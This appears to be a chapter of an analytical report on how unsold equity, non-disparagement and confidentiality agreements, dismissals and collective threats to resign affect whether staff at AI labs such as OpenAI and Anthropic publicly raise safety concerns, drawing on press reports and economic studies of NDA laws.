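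### Whether staff spoke more freely after selling

No study seems to have tested whether AI researchers speak out more after they sell shares. The events around Anthropic's flotation offer limited evidence, and not all of it supports the idea that unsold equity keeps people quiet.

Unsold equity does not silence everyone, since some staff spoke before they could sell on the stock market. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that when Coxon resigned in September, Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff members endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. They spoke two months before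 a flotation that stood to make many of their colleagues rich.

But we can infer little from their example about a junior researcher with a specific complaint. These were prominent people at a company that has long discussed such dangers in public, and agreeing that AI could be catastrophic is easier than accusing one's own managers of cutting short a particular test.

The evidence from after the flotation is even weaker. Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the first day of trading, but he had no Anthropic shares to sell. Three former employees, among others, told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. They may have waited for the flotation to speak, or Nolan may have asked them then because it was in the news.

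It is also too soon to expect much, because most employee shares were still locked up in early December 2026. Nobody outside the company knew how many employees had sold the 10% they were allowed to sell. The release of shares after the 2026 results will be a better test. If people have been keeping quiet because of their unsold shares, public criticism should increase then, especially from those with large vested holdings and few unvested shares. If unvested shares are the main obstacle, the release should make little difference to recent hires, who will still lose most of their equity if they leave.

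## Non-disparagement agreements and threats to earned equity

Employees normally keep their vested shares, whatever they later say about the company. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose theirs unless they promised never to criticise the company. They also had to keep the promise secret.

In the threshold model, someone who is already leaving has only the expected penalties to fear. OpenAI's agreement could make those penalties very large.

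### How OpenAI's exit process worked

The journalist Kelsey Piper described the process in two reports for the news site Vox. On 17 May 2024, Piper, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024), revealed the agreement. Five days later Vox published the second report, *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees*, along with key documents. The process went roughly like this:

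1. Staff earned equity in the form of units. Under the incorporation documents of the company that held this equity, a former employee would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. A general release is a promise not to bring legal claims over past events.

2. On leaving, the employee received a letter that repeated the 60-day condition in plain language.

3. The agreement they had to sign went well beyond a release. It barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post that followed Piper's reports, quotes a clause making the employee liable for all damages the company might incur from a breach.

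4. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review them, and an OpenAI representative answered that the company required a signature within seven days. A representative told another, who had asked for two more weeks, that refusing to sign could affect their equity.

5. One person refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he could not take part in future share sales.

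Former staff could usually sell their units only when OpenAI arranged a sale. Excluding them from those sales could therefore have much the same effect as a clawback, while allowing the company to say truthfully that it had never taken anyone's vested equity.

The incorporation documents gave the company "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. They also let it decide who could sell their equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

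Such a threat reverses the usual effect of vesting. The researcher in the earlier example has 20,000 shares that vest over four years and are now worth $300 each.

| | Leaves after 12 months | Leaves after 24 months | Leaves after 36 months | Leaves after 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares lost by leaving | $4.5 million | $3 million | $1.5 million | $0 |
| Vested shares at risk for refusing to sign | $1.5 million | $3 million | $4.5 million | $6 million |

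With ordinary vesting, the researcher has less to lose by leaving as each year passes. If the company can also cancel vested shares, a researcher who leaves without signing risks the whole $6 million, no matter when they leave. The longest-serving employees, who probably know the most, have the most vested equity to lose.

The power to cancel a dismissed employee's equity could also discourage current employees from objecting. After 36 months, the researcher would lose a net $1 million by being dismissed and moving to the rival lab, and would object if they valued the change at more than $2 million. If they also saw a one in ten chance that the company would cancel their $4.5 million of vested shares, the threshold would rise to $2.9 million. If they were certain of it, the threshold would be $11 million. But many OpenAI employees apparently did not know about the clause, so it could not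 have deterred them.

### Who signed, and why

According to Piper, most former employees gave in to the pressure. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that he had signed only to avoid losing his vested equity (Fortune, 2024).

A former OpenAI employee who had moved to the evaluator METR commented on the *Canaries* post that losing the equity had never come to mind. This person had assumed that the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and later received legal advice that it was probably unenforceable. Having signed it still mattered to them, because METR's work depends on labs trusting its staff to keep their promises. Even an agreement that would fail in court can therefore restrain people who take their promises seriously.

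It is unclear whether a court would have enforced the agreement. A contract generally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering equity that the employee had already earned, so the employee could have argued that the agreement was invalid. But few people would want to risk several million dollars on that argument with a week to decide.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. He had resigned after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as AI approached human-level ability, and he believed at the time that he was giving up his equity for good. Because he had not signed, he could publicly confirm what the company had asked of him. The *Canaries* post estimated that more than 500 people may have signed. Many of them stood to gain from a financial risk that Kokotajlo took alone, which is an example of the free-rider problem.

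### Altman's account and the reversal

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the day after the first report. He wrote that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, that the company had never used it, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

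The leaked documents made it harder to believe that OpenAI's leaders had not known about the clauses. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, which included clauses on cancelling equity and restricting sales, on 10 April 2023. Kwon had signed a letter stating the 60-day condition, and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman's signature does not prove that he knew, since chief executives do sign long legal documents without reading every clause. It is harder to see how Kwon could have missed the meaning of the letter. Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into documents Altman signed without his knowledge, and the company did not answer directly.

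OpenAI announced a fuller reversal on 22 May. It promised never to take away vested equity, even from people who had not signed, and said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers. It also released former employees from their existing non-disparagement obligations, unless those obligations were mutual.

In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Such terms are probably most common when senior people negotiate their own exits. If so, the exception may have left some of the people who knew the most still restricted. Piper also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet promised to stop excluding people from share sales for refusing to sign or for criticising the company.

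The release did not immediately free everyone to talk. In some emails to former employees, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, while in others it released them only from particular clauses. One recipient realised that they could now criticise OpenAI but might still have to hide that they had ever promised not to. They asked for permission to mention the old agreement, and OpenAI gave it. When the *Canaries* post appeared, only five people had publicly reported being released.

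OpenAI reversed a roughly five-year-old policy within five days of the first report, which is good evidence that staff at a frontier lab can have leverage. According to Piper's sources, the news caused a "firestorm" inside the company. But this dispute was unusually favourable to employees. Everyone with vested units had a personal stake in the outcome, and the company could concede while giving up little, since by its own account it had never cancelled any equity. If employees demanded that the company delay a model, each of them would gain much less and the company would lose far more by agreeing.

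### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms, but it did not tie them to vested equity. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on an online forum that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that this practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June, and that it would not enforce existing agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI and grades companies on safety, counted his statement as a public renunciation of the clauses.

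McCandlish wrote in the statement that people who had signed were free to say so, and regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about this. Someone who had signed one disputed this, replying that theirs was clear and explicitly forbade them to discuss its existence or terms. Anthropic answered that it was not denying having offered confidential agreements, only saying that everyone could now talk about them. It also released that person from their entire agreement, including the parts unrelated to safety.

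Critics asked why Anthropic waited until July to disclose any of this, when OpenAI's agreements had been in the news since May. Anthropic began changing its documents about two weeks after Piper's first report, but explained its position publicly only after someone outside the company accused it of using secret agreements.

The two companies' terms had some of the same effect on public discussion, but the financial pressure was very different. Severance is money that a departing employee has not yet earned. A researcher on a $500,000 salary who turned down three months' severance would give up $125,000. In the example above, the researcher who refused an agreement like OpenAI's after 24 months would put $3 million at risk.

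| | OpenAI before May 2024 | Anthropic before June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What refusing could cost | Vested equity, or the chance to sell it | Severance pay |
| Who was affected | Departing staff generally | Mainly people offered severance |
| Could a signatory reveal the agreement? | No | Not in at least some cases |

Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off. One person who left Anthropic in mid-2023 reported that the company had never offered them a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause. So a researcher who resigned in protest would often have avoided the clause, but one fired for objecting might well have faced it just after losing their salary.

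### What the labs promise now

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company manages severe risks, rules out non-disparagement terms that could discourage employees, former employees or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause Anthropic does offer must allow people to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists.

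This is a stronger promise than a forum comment, but it has limits. A former employee who wants to accuse executives of dishonesty may not know whether the company would treat that as a safety concern. The company can also change the policy, though it has promised to publish any new version by the date it takes effect. The promise also doesn't remove a separate duty to keep information confidential.

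OpenAI's May 2024 commitment covered its standard departure papers, so it did not rule out terms that the company negotiates individually. It is not publicly clear what Google DeepMind and xAI ask departing staff to sign.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Meta reasonable scores for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, but concludes that Meta undermines the policy by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A researcher deciding whether to speak will probably pay more attention to how a company has treated earlier critics than to its written policy.

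### When silence looks like contentment

An ordinary non-disparagement clause hides criticism. If the clause is itself secret, it also hides the reason that nobody is criticising.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people leave each of two labs. At the careless lab, 40 of them have serious criticisms of its safety work, and at the careful lab, ten do. If half of the critics speak publicly, outsiders hear from 20 former employees of the careless lab and five of the careful one. But if the careless lab gets everyone to sign a non-disparagement agreement and only one in 20 of its critics still speaks, outsiders hear from two, and the careless lab looks better than the careful one. Outsiders who knew about the agreement could disregard the silence, but they have no reason to if the agreement is secret.

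Former employees' silence misleads current employees, among others. A researcher with doubts about a launch may see respected colleagues leave without complaint and conclude that the doubts are unusual. The silence also makes it harder for current employees to organise. OpenAI staff who did not know what the company would ask of them when they left could not consider it when deciding whether to join or how soon to sell their equity.

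Secrecy makes it harder for recruits to judge other employers. A safety researcher who wants to leave a careless lab for a careful one has to know which labs are careful, and former employees are among the few people who can say. The problem is worse when there are only a few labs, because an agreement at one of them silences a larger share of the people who can compare them. But employer concentration does not explain the agreements themselves. Employers in many less concentrated industries use similar clauses, and competition among 50 labs would not remove a term that applicants don't know about.

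Governments and evaluators hire former lab employees too. The *Canaries* post listed former OpenAI staff who had moved to AI policy and safety evaluation, some in senior posts at government institutes, and asked how people could evaluate a company they had promised not to criticise. A commenter thought this exaggerated the problem, since officials and evaluators usually have other reasons to avoid attacking a company in public. That is fair, but they may still need to give frank opinions in private, and the quoted clause covered disparaging remarks to "any third party".

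Secrecy also cast suspicion on people who had never signed the agreement. Three people on the original list replied that they had not signed, and their names were removed. The post proposed that everyone free of the agreement say so, which would make the silence of the rest more noticeable. This would work only if nearly everyone took part, since a person might stay silent because they are still bound, are unsure whether they are, or have not seen the post.

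### What happened when states narrowed NDAs

The best evidence that non-disparagement agreements suppress criticism comes from ordinary workplaces. In the United States, nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) cover about 57% of workers, and 88% of firms use them for at least some staff. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) studies the effects of laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois that stopped employers from using NDAs to conceal unlawful conduct at work. The laws took effect between January 2019 and January 2020. The study includes non-disparagement clauses in what it calls broad NDAs, because employers often combine them with nondisclosure clauses.

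The economists analysed Glassdoor reviews of employers. They compared how ratings changed after California's law in industries that use NDAs heavily and in industries that use them less, then compared that difference with the same difference in states without a new law. They used the other states and industries as comparisons because workers everywhere might have grown more critical during those years. Suppose ratings in California fell by 0.3 points in industries that use NDAs heavily and by 0.1 in the others, a difference of 0.2. If the difference in other states was 0.05, the estimated effect of the law would be a fall of 0.15 points.

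Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) summarises the published results:

- Average ratings fell by about 6%, mostly because of firms that already had low ratings.
- Mentions of harassment rose by 24%.
- Reviewers wrote about 8% more about the disadvantages of their workplace, but no more about its advantages.
- Advice to management increased by 6%.

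Workers also became less likely to hide identifying details, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation. A 2022 draft, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, had found very similar effects on ratings and content. It also found evidence that complaints to federal agencies rose, so the change was not confined to anonymous websites.

All three laws both narrowed NDAs and protected workers from retaliation for speaking, and the study cannot fully separate the effects of these two changes. The draft attributed 20–30% of the effects on ratings and concealment to news coverage, which peaked around the time the laws passed. Employees may have learned from the news that they could speak, or become angrier about what they had experienced.

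*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that firms also received more press coverage after states weakened NDAs, particularly about legal issues and corporate responsibility. The articles became more negative and moved share prices more. This gives some support to the worry that a public warning could reduce the value of employees' shares, though most of these firms were very different from AI labs.

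### Effects on working conditions

More criticism is useful if it leads employers to improve. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an early draft, examines 13 states that restricted NDAs between 2018 and 2020. This broader group includes states whose laws dealt mainly with sexual harassment. The paper compares locations of the same company in states with and without the new laws, which helps rule out company-wide changes.

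Injuries, safety violations, and employment violations such as wage theft and discrimination fell at the locations covered by the laws, and fewer people left their jobs. DeHaan and colleagues counted total injuries and also found that total hours worked had fallen, so some of the drop in injuries may be due to fewer hours worked rather than safer workplaces.

The researchers also used about 50 million job advertisements to measure how quickly companies filled vacancies. The laws shortened the average time of 38.5 days by about 2%, or less than a day. Comparing neighbouring counties across state borders gave a reduction of about 3%.

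Their explanation resembles the problem of the two labs. Once NDAs are common, applicants learn little from the absence of complaints, so a company that improves its conditions gets little credit for it. A company that drops its NDAs while its competitors keep theirs receives all the criticism, and applicants have no good way to tell that it is more open. Companies may therefore keep using NDAs even though most would be better off if all of them stopped.

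The laws had no significant effect on how fast employers filled high-skill jobs, which is the finding that most complicates applying this research to AI labs. deHaan and colleagues suggest that skilled applicants have other sources of information. Frontier researchers often know people at rival labs and may hear privately what nobody will say in public. But private conversations do little to inform regulators, journalists or graduate students without connections, and they depend on former employees being willing to break a secrecy clause.

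None of these studies covered warnings about AI, which often concern lawful conduct and so fall outside these laws. The results make it likely that broad agreements keep some safety criticism from the public, but they are not enough to estimate how much.

### The employers' case

Employers have reasons for wanting non-disparagement clauses. A dismissed employee may have an incomplete or distorted idea of why they lost their job, and the company may be unable to reply without exposing a colleague's private complaint or inviting a lawsuit. Even an unfounded accusation can take a lot of time to answer. By offering severance in exchange for the clause, the employer can pay to end the dispute.

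That is a better argument for a limited agreement than for a lifetime one. Companies can already sue for defamation over many damaging false statements, so a non-disparagement clause matters most when the criticism is true or a matter of opinion. Companies also don't need the clause to protect trade secrets, because an ordinary NDA can do that, and every state that narrowed NDAs still allows them for this purpose.

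Employers can also argue that employees accept the bargain freely. This is plausible when a company offers a few months' extra pay and enough time to consult a lawyer. It is much less plausible when employees have a week to sign or lose equity that has already vested. Even a fair bargain leaves out everyone else with an interest in the information. For example, a researcher might reasonably accept $125,000 to stay quiet about a problem that puts millions of people at risk.

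If the law prevented employers from buying silence, they might pay departing workers less. Evidence from California's STAND Act, which limits secret settlements in harassment and assault cases, is fairly reassuring. A policy brief by Stanford's Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) reports that the law did not cause the dramatic harms critics had predicted, and presents evidence that it improved survivors' lives. The effect on severance at an AI lab might be different, because the employer is often paying to end an argument rather than to settle a legal claim it could lose.

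Critics of mutual non-disparagement agreements can overlook the protection they give researchers. A researcher who leaves after a dispute may badly need the former employer not to disparage them, especially when only a few other labs could hire them. Releasing the researcher while still binding the company would protect the researcher better than cancelling the whole agreement, but a company has little reason to accept those terms unless it is worried about its reputation.

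Confidentiality can also be useful to a company, because if everyone knows what one departing employee received, the next will ask for as much. The company can avoid this by keeping the amount secret while letting people disclose the non-disparagement clause, an arrangement compatible with Anthropic's current policy.

Restricting these agreements can have unintended costs. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, found that start-ups affected by laws weakening NDAs hired fewer women and raised less venture capital, although they promoted more women. The economists think the laws made these firms more worried about legal risk. By contrast, deHaan and colleagues found that profitability rose at established public companies, but this comparison was weaker than their others because they had to classify companies by headquarters location.

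OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew their standard non-disparagement clauses in 2024, with little visible damage to either company. Both kept hiring rapidly afterward.

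## Confidentiality rules and dismissal

Labs that have given up non-disparagement agreements still have confidentiality rules, which bind current employees as well as former ones. A researcher who breaks one can lose their job and their unvested equity. Labs need these rules, but a very broad rule also lets a company choose whom to punish.

### How a broad rule gives an employer discretion

Almost everything a safety researcher knows about an unreleased model is confidential. Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024) quotes the June 2024 open letter, whose signatories wrote that AI companies hold non-public information about what their systems can do, how adequate their safeguards are and how likely various harms are. A researcher can hardly discuss a safety concern without touching on one of these subjects.

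Researchers cannot always avoid talking to outsiders. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and somebody has to explain the models to the evaluators. If a manager approves these conversations informally and the company later takes a stricter view, the researcher may have no written approval to rely on.

As an invented example, suppose a researcher has 50 conversations a year with outsiders, and each has a 5% chance of including something that a broad confidentiality rule technically covers. The chance of at least one breach in a year is 92%. If a narrower rule reduces the chance per conversation to 0.1%, the yearly chance falls to about 5%. A company with the broad rule will ignore most breaches, since they do no harm. But if it wants to dismiss a critic, it can search their messages and will probably find a breach.

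Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, so a lab usually doesn't need a confidentiality breach to dismiss a researcher. But a breach gives the lab a reason to cite if the researcher alleges retaliation.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

The three people OpenAI dismissed all worked on safety. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni also worked on that investigation, and on commitments between companies to keep their models monitorable, meaning people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice bad behaviour. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

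The main public events were:

- 1 September: The news site The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the concerns it raised. The three later denied being its source.
- 9 September: The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI why it had given METR data for only a limited period. A footnote in the letter linked to one of Korbak's posts.
- 10 and 11 September: Balesni wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.
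- 1 October: The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).
- 8 October: The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.
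- 9 October: OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals as a response to a breach of trust.

The two accounts below come from that letter, from Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), and from NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reason | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | The stated reasons are a pretext |
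| Korbak | No details published | OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was his job |
| Balesni | No details published | OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations; he had removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | No details published | She accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's inbox and told the executive within minutes |
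| Outside evaluators | The misconduct went beyond work with an evaluator | Their outside contacts were part of their jobs |
| Speaking out | The company does not dismiss people for raising concerns | The company punished them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders |

Korbak and Balesni agree with the company that they were in close contact with outsiders, and Wang agrees that she opened an email she should not have seen. They disagree with the company about whether it had permitted this conduct and whether it would have dismissed others for it.

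Wang's case should be the easiest to check. She had access to the inbox for recruiting work and said she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Email logs and IT requests would show how many messages she opened and when she reported the problem. The company would have a weak reason to dismiss her if she clicked once by accident, and a stronger one if she read messages repeatedly.

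OpenAI does not seem to dismiss people for public criticism alone. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 employees signed a petition supporting slowing, or "pacing", frontier development. Tech Times UK found no reporting that linked the three researchers' posts to their dismissal. But a company may tolerate general warnings and still object when an employee gives detailed information to an outsider who can check the company's claims. If that happened here, Korbak could have been right in September that he was free to criticise OpenAI and still have lost his job over METR.

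OpenAI has not published the information it says the three researchers mishandled, the policies they broke or the findings of its investigation. It is also unclear whether their managers had approved the contacts, or whether colleagues had done similar things without punishment. The researchers mention a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, and say that nobody raised it with them. METR declined to comment to NPR.

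The company could hardly describe a leak in detail without repeating what leaked, and employers usually avoid discussing former staff. These reasons may explain some of its silence, but not why it would give Korbak no specifics in private. He said he never learned which messages were at issue, and Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three of them directly.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That had not happened by mid-November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed METR among the outside assessors the company would embed.

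None of the three appears to have announced a new job by early December 2026. Before OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Balesni at Apollo Research and Wang at Britain's AI Security Institute, so they know several places that might hire them. But these employers handle confidential information, and the evaluators depend on labs trusting them with it. An accusation of mishandling secrets could therefore damage a safety researcher's job prospects elsewhere more than, say, one of missing deadlines.

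### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. Most of the public detail comes from Aschenbrenner himself, as thezvi noted in *OpenAI #8*.

That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's protection against foreign spies badly inadequate. After a security incident he sent the memo to some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so. It later questioned him, searched his messages and fired him. The alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said he had first removed anything sensitive, and that colleagues shared ideas this way all the time.

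Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason it fired him instead of giving him another warning. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and the company disputed his description of its security.

Balesni offers much the same defence. Both men say they removed the sensitive details and followed the norms of the time. Perhaps OpenAI never told its staff clearly what they could share, even after the first dispute. But someone who had leaked carelessly would probably offer the same defence, so the similarity doesn't settle either case.

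Aschenbrenner had complained to the board before he was dismissed, and he says the company explicitly linked the complaint to his dismissal. No comparable statement has emerged from the 2026 dismissals, although Korbak says that OpenAI named his contact with METR as the reason. If Aschenbrenner is right, the company believed he had broken a rule but would have kept him on if he had not also complained to the board.

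After his dismissal, he started an investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion within about a year. This was an extraordinary outside option, but it took him out of safety research at a frontier lab.

### Why labs need some secrecy

In his own memo, Aschenbrenner argued for keeping secrets better. A foreign government or criminal group that stole a powerful model could remove its safeguards. Some safety findings are also dangerous themselves. A full description of how AI agents broke into a company's servers might help someone repeat the attack, and a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may produce usable instructions.

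Trade secrets are harder to separate from safety information. Korbak had worked on why OpenAI's Astra-class models were harder to monitor, and a complete explanation might show competitors how to build them. Balesni's work raised the same difficulty. Companies can't agree to avoid designs that are hard to monitor without revealing something about their own designs to each other, and those designs are among their most valuable secrets.

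Strict enforcement of confidentiality rules can even help outside evaluators. A lab that trusts its staff and evaluators to keep secrets can safely show them more. After a careless leak, it might restrict everyone's access, including that of researchers who did nothing wrong.

These are good reasons to protect model files, designs and dangerous instructions, but weaker reasons to hide that a test failed or that the company shortened it. Such facts can embarrass a company without helping an attacker or a competitor much.

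### Telling enforcement from retaliation

A dismissal can be both a response to a real breach and a punishment for dissent. To judge whether dissent played a part, an investigator can ask whether the company would have dismissed someone who committed the same breach but had never criticised the company. Nobody can observe that directly, so the investigator has to look at the rules, how the company treated other people, and who reviewed the decision.

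A company has a stronger case for dismissal if it can produce a policy, dated before the conduct, that prohibited it. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Korbak and colleagues reply that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was still developing its policies during the work. They asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. According to NPR, a research leader at OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations in a memo to staff. This casts some doubt on OpenAI's claim that its policies were clear, although they could have been clear about some conduct and vague about the rest.

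**Equal treatment.** Suppose 40 employees share similar information with outsiders, ten of them have publicly criticised the company, and the company dismisses three of the 40, all critics. If it had picked the three at random, the chance of getting only critics would be about 1%, so the result would be strong grounds for suspicion. But if 30 of the 40 were critics, the chance would be 41%, and the same result would give very little reason for suspicion.

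The second case may be closer to OpenAI's. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) notes that all three fired employees had regularly posted about AI safety in the weeks before. But many of their colleagues had also called for a slower pace. A fair comparison would also need to account for what each person shared. Those who worked most closely with METR had more opportunities to break the rules, whatever they thought of the company.

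A reviewer from outside the company's management could read the confidential messages without publishing them, which would largely answer the objection that explaining a dismissal reveals secrets. The reviewer would need access to comparable cases and should hear from the researcher before the decision is final. If the executives whose decisions the researcher questioned run the investigation themselves, colleagues have much less reason to believe the result, even if it is correct.

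A narrower confidentiality rule would not fully solve the problem, because a company can give other reasons for a dismissal. According to CNN (2026), OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, in January 2026 over a disputed allegation of sex discrimination. The same questions about equal treatment and independent review apply to her case.

### The chilling effect

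A dismissal can silence the employees who remain, which economists and lawyers call a chilling effect. In the threshold model, colleagues who see a dismissal raise their estimate of the chance that they will lose their own jobs if they speak, and some then stay quiet.

Suppose a researcher expects speaking up to be worth $100,000, as in the earlier example, and would lose $400,000 if dismissed. They think the company is equally likely to be tolerant, firing 5% of people who object, or strict, firing 35%, so they put their own risk at 20%. Then the company fires a colleague who had objected. A strict company is seven times as likely as a tolerant one to do this, so the researcher now thinks there is an 87.5% chance that the company is strict.

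| | Before the dismissal | Researcher is sure it was for objecting | Researcher thinks there is an even chance it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk of dismissal | 20% | 31% | 26% |
| Expected loss from speaking | $80,000 | $125,000 | $102,500 |
| Decision | Speaks | Stays silent | Stays silent |

Even a researcher who thinks the company's explanation has a 50% chance of being true stays silent. If the company could prove that the dismissal had nothing to do with objecting, the researcher's estimate of the risk would stay at 20% and they would still speak. An unexplained dismissal can therefore do more damage than a well-documented one, even if no one intended it as a warning.

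Employer concentration makes this worse by increasing the loss from dismissal. If the loss were $200,000, the expected cost would rise only from $40,000 to about $62,500, and the researcher would speak up in every column of the table.

The effect can also reach people who have no complaint. An engineer whose job includes answering an evaluator's questions may start sending every reply through the legal department, or answering only what the evaluator asks. Korbak and colleagues worried about this as well as about dissent. Wang warned staff more bluntly that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

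So far, the claim that dismissals silence other employees comes from people with a strong interest in the dispute, and nobody has published measurements of the effect. Some employees evidently kept talking, since Forlini describes continued debate inside OpenAI after the dismissals. Anger at a dismissal might also prompt some otherwise silent people to speak.

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was already a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI. He said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Such influence can discourage researchers even if no one is fired.

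A good test would compare the number and content of internal safety concerns before and after 1 October, preferably alongside the same figures from another lab. A fall at OpenAI alone would suggest a chilling effect, but it could also mean that there was less to report after the Hugging Face investigation ended. The content would help distinguish these explanations, because if fear is the cause, the concerns staff still raise should be more serious on average, much as Dahl and Knepper expected of harassment complaints.

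An anonymous survey could ask staff whether they had held back a concern, and evaluators could record whether the lab's answers had become slower or less candid. OpenAI and its evaluators hold most of the data for such a test.

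## Resignations, open letters and collective threats to leave

People who resign can choose when to leave, unlike the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. Those who threaten to resign together may not have to leave at all. The largest such threat at a frontier lab succeeded within days, but it did not concern testing or delaying a model.

### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

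OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. By Monday, staff were circulating a letter that called on the directors to resign and reinstate him. About 500 people signed at first, including several executives, and more than 700 had signed by that afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman was back within two days, and nobody had to carry out the threat to quit.

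The signatories had an unusually good outside option. City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns* reports that Microsoft had offered all of them jobs in a new research unit under Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman. They would have had the same boss, the same colleagues and similar work. Both conditions for leverage held, since the signatories would have lost little by leaving and the board could hardly have run the company with the other 23 employees.

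The employees also had a financial interest in staying loyal to Altman. OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt.

The board was also under pressure from investors, who were trying to bring Altman back, and Microsoft had signalled that it would not oppose his return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. It is unclear from this episode alone whether the staff would have won without this outside pressure. The number of signatures may also overstate how strongly staff felt, because with only 23 names missing, anyone who privately agreed with the board had a reason to sign anyway.

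Safety researchers arguably lost something by this victory, because the staff used their leverage to remove most of OpenAI's directors. The directors had a duty to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, and a researcher could take a complaint about the chief executive to them.

### Leaving to start a rival

In late 2020 and early 2021 a group of senior OpenAI staff, including the vice-president of research, Dario Amodei, left and founded Anthropic. They had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's direction and its approach to safety. Investors put $124 million into Anthropic's first funding round, which gave the group an outside option that few researchers have.

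The departure of Anthropic's founders did not stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. It had a larger effect on the job market, because Anthropic gave later critics of OpenAI another place to work and so improved the outside options of people who stayed.

But Anthropic's founding also added a competitor. Jacob Coxon, who did research at both companies, said when he resigned from Anthropic that the two were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). If he is right, Anthropic's founders made it harder for any lab to slow down, although they also made it easier for researchers to leave one. Someone who thinks Anthropic is much more careful than its rivals would judge this trade-off more favourably.

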